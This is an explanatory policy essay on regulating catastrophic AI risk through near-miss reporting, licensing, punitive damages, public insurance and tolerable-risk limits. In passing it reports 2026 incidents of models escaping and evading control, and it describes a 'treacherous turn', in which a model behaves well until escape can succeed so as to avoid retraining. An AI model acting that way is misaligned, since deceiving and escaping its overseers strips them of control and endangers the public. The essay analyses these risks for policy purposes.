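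Regulators can learn from a crisis which of their assumptions were wrong. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed 24 stress tests in a row, and people accepted that the model behind the tests was useless only after a wave of defaults. AI regulators could learn in the same way from a loss that could be compensated or, far more terribly, from mass death, but not from extinction. A long period without extinction would also be weak evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

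Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in a 1980 book on controlling technology. A new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, they depend on it and find it hard to change. Waiting for the evidence was expensive in banking, but regulators got another chance to regulate.

### What near misses can teach

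A regulator that can't wait for a catastrophe might learn from near misses, in which something goes badly wrong but does little damage. The nuclear industry had one before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

An engineer at the company that had supplied the reactor warned in a memo that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Thirteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. The presidential commission on the accident found that the company had still not sent new instructions by then.

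Regulators can learn from a near miss instead of a crisis only if somebody recognises and reports it. The warning has to reach everyone who runs a similar system, and someone has to be able to make them act on it. The near miss also has to have a similar cause to the disaster regulators fear, or they will fix the wrong thing.

Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect reports in a common format from developers' own testers, contractors, independent researchers and government testers. The reports would cover dangerous abilities, signs that a model was evading control, security breaches, and hidden faults such as a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. Officials would revise the format at least once a year, and sooner if a new kind of problem appeared. Because the clearinghouse would start as a voluntary pilot, a developer could withhold its most embarrassing cases.

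The Hugging Face attack was a near miss that did lead to some action. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees promised a public technical account and said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The journalist Garrison Lovely wanted the United States to go further and ban training runs larger than those that produced the escaped models.

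Congress had not passed the bill by November, four months after the attack. Congress took nearly two years after Lehman's bankruptcy to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, even under pressure from mass unemployment, and a near miss leaves most voters unharmed. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim argues that a crisis pushes Congress to act more than anything else does. He suggests that the White House deciding on its own who may use a dangerous model might count as a crisis.

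People can also draw false comfort from a near miss. After the Irregular breaches, Anthropic found trouble in about one in 23,500 of the test runs it reviewed. Even at that low rate, a million similar runs each day would produce more than 40 incidents.

A simple calculation shows when near misses give enough warning. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail at once. Each safeguard fails in one attempt out of 100, and a near miss is an attempt in which exactly two fail. The right-hand column adds a common cause that defeats all three once in 10,000 attempts.

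| Per million attempts | Safeguards fail independently | A common cause sometimes defeats all three |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 297 | 297 |
| Disasters | 1 | 101 |
| Near misses for each disaster | 297 | About 3 |

A regulator who counted near misses would see the same number in both cases, although disasters are about 100 times as likely in the second. If safeguards all miss the same problems, the first disaster may come with hardly any warning.

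Loss of control could be even harder to learn from. A model with the goal of escaping, if it predicted that a failed attempt would lead to retraining, might behave well until it could succeed. Researchers call this a treacherous turn, and it would come without any near misses. The models in this year's incidents did not wait, so developers could study their behaviour, but regulators can't assume that a more capable model would also act too soon.

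### A licence before the event

A Common Dreams essay from October 13, 2026, proposes stopping dangerous models before they can do harm. Its author argues that the state grants shareholders limited liability on the understanding that somebody will insure against, regulate or compensate for the harm their company does. If nobody can compensate for the harm, the only option left is to regulate beforehand.

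Under the proposal, Congress would bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they had a federal licence. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would need one too. A developer would have to submit its models for independent evaluation before deployment, and hold insurance or contribute to compensation funds in proportion to the harm its models could plausibly cause. The government could halt training or deployment, and no contract could override the order, which matters for a company with commitments like Anthropic's.

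Executives who certified a model as safe without due care would face civil and criminal liability that their company and its insurers could not cover. This liability could deter carelessness about even the worst risks if prosecutors acted on a careless certificate before anyone was hurt, since no trial could follow extinction.

The author wanted Congress to act before Anthropic's share sale, because once pension funds owned part of the company, millions of savers would have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Congress did not act before the sale. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November.

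Investors have tolerated short interruptions so far. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, Mint's *Anthropic pulls new AI models. What it means for an IPO* quoted Jay Ritter, a historian of share offerings, who correctly expected the company to go public anyway. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in November. Neither case tests the long pause that the essay warns about.

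Some people think the United States already has a kind of licensing. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that an executive order setting up supposedly voluntary tests had in practice made government approval compulsory. It cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence. Officials can clearly stop a model for a few weeks, but a licence law would also specify what developers had to prove and the procedure to follow.

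A licensing agency would need evaluations good enough to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Even if it didn't publish a probability of catastrophe, its pass mark would imply one that it was willing to tolerate. The essay doesn't suggest what that probability should be. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and hardly anyone would license a model at that level of risk. The decision would be harder at 1% or 0.01%, and the agency might not be able to tell those risks apart.

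### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to use the courts instead. If a developer caused a smaller accident that indicated uninsurable risk, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' actual losses. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still existed and had the money to pay.

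Suppose a careless practice has a yearly chance *p* of causing a small accident and a yearly chance *q* of causing a catastrophe with harm *H*. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive award for each small accident should be:

(q × H) / p

If the small accident has a 10% chance and does $100 million of damage, and the catastrophe has a 0.01% chance and would do $10 trillion, the award is $10 billion. The largest developers could pay that. But if the jury thinks the catastrophe is ten times less likely, the award falls to $1 billion. The method needs an estimate of *q* as much as licensing does, and a jury would have to make that estimate.

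Trout doubts that this would work. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and he thinks it might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the actual damages. He also expects juries' estimates to vary so much that a developer might benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

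Trout has a rival proposal to promote, but his criticisms are reasonable. Still, he doesn't dwell on one advantage of Weil's idea, which is that it gives developers a strong financial reason to learn from near misses, provided that these hurt somebody who can sue. It would do nothing about a danger that causes no small accidents first.

### A public insurer

Private insurers have good reasons to avoid some risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the usual tests of insurability to a 1982 work by Berliner. Among other things, losses should happen by chance, the largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer. An AI catastrophe fails the test of limited loss because it could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

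Trout would therefore make the government the insurer. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. An agency would decide how bad various disasters would be, and a survey of experts would estimate how likely they were. The fee is roughly the probability multiplied by the harm. For a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic ($16 trillion), it would be:

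| Estimated chance of disaster per training run | Fee |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $160 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $16 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $160 billion |

The fee is a minor expense at the top of the table, but at the bottom it is more than all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. A developer could lower its fee by convincing the experts that its next model would be safer.

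Developers know the most about their models, so Trout wants them in the survey even though they would like a low fee. He uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the others to say that a disaster is more likely than one in 1,000, and 30% do, those who said so get a reward. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person can expect to do best by answering honestly.

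Trout adds some protections: independent experts would greatly outnumber developers, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, and it would fine developers who colluded. But the survey rewards surprising agreement rather than accuracy, and there is no series of past catastrophes to check the answers against. If the experts share a mistake, the fee will reflect it even if they all answer honestly. Trout says the method needs more testing.

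The fees would pay for safety research through a second mechanism, quadratic financing. If several developers contribute amounts *c* to the same project, its total funding is:

(sum of √c)²

If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets $5 million. If five developers give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million and the project gets $25 million. Developers therefore have a reason to support research that helps all of them, but also to split one contribution among several fake donors, which the government would have to police.

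The scheme can't truly insure against extinction, since Trout concedes that governments are "also judgment-proof" against it. He also describes the scheme as a tax on the risk, which is more accurate. A tax can make developers more careful even if nobody can ever file a claim. In his companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation. A rich developer in a race might pay the fee and carry on, so somebody would still need the power to stop it.

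### What caution costs

The objection from irreversibility can also count against caution. If an AI system could help researchers cure a disease sooner, people who die during a delay are lost for good. Suppose a year's delay would cost one million lives that way. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than this:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction needed |
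|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 0.1 points |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.0125 points |

A person who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction. But the delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe, not just postpone it. If developers wait a year and then release the same model with the same faults, the delay will have caused the million deaths without reducing the risk.

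Licensing can also do lasting damage to an industry. The Daily Wire opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* cites India's decades of industrial permits, which favoured big companies with lawyers and political friends and held back innovation. India was rationing capital across ordinary industries, so its experience is weak evidence about safety licences for a few AI developers. The Common Dreams essay argues that licensing made medicines, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying them. Nuclear power is an awkward example, because US utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for decades after Three Mile Island and kept burning coal, which also kills people. High costs and weak demand were major reasons for this, and strict rules probably were too.

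The Daily Wire piece proposes regulating "demonstrated risk", including through guardrails for the largest models. This is a sensible way to avoid needless caution when losses can be compensated. It can't be the whole policy for extinction risk, because no one would survive a full demonstration of that risk.

### Choosing a tolerable probability

Since delay has disadvantages, a regulator can't insist on zero risk. Safety regulators in other fields set limits on risk instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees industrial hazards, treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that would kill exactly 50, that limit equals an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Applying the same average to an accident that would kill eight billion people gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year.

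Nobody could show that an AI model met that limit. A regulator would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to establish from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance was below even one in 1,000. The estimate would have to come from a theory of how the model could fail, tested against near misses and experiments on parts of the problem.

The regulator would also have to know how much its decision changes the risk. Refusing a licence reduces the risk only a little if a rival trains a similar model the next month, and more if the refusal leads others to slow down. If the regulator tolerates a total risk of one in 10,000 a year and expects ten large training runs in that year, each run can carry a risk of only about one in 100,000.

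Disagreement among experts makes a low limit harder to meet. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half at one in a million, and the regulator has no reason to trust either group more, the average is about 0.5%, far above a limit of one in 10,000. To meet that limit, the optimists would have to reduce the regulator's confidence in the pessimists' estimate to below 1%.

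Better science could narrow that disagreement, but it can't determine how much risk is worth taking for a cure or for economic growth. The Common Dreams essay complains that the public bears the risk but was never asked whether to accept it. A national legislature could put the question to its own voters, though people in other countries would face the same danger without a vote.
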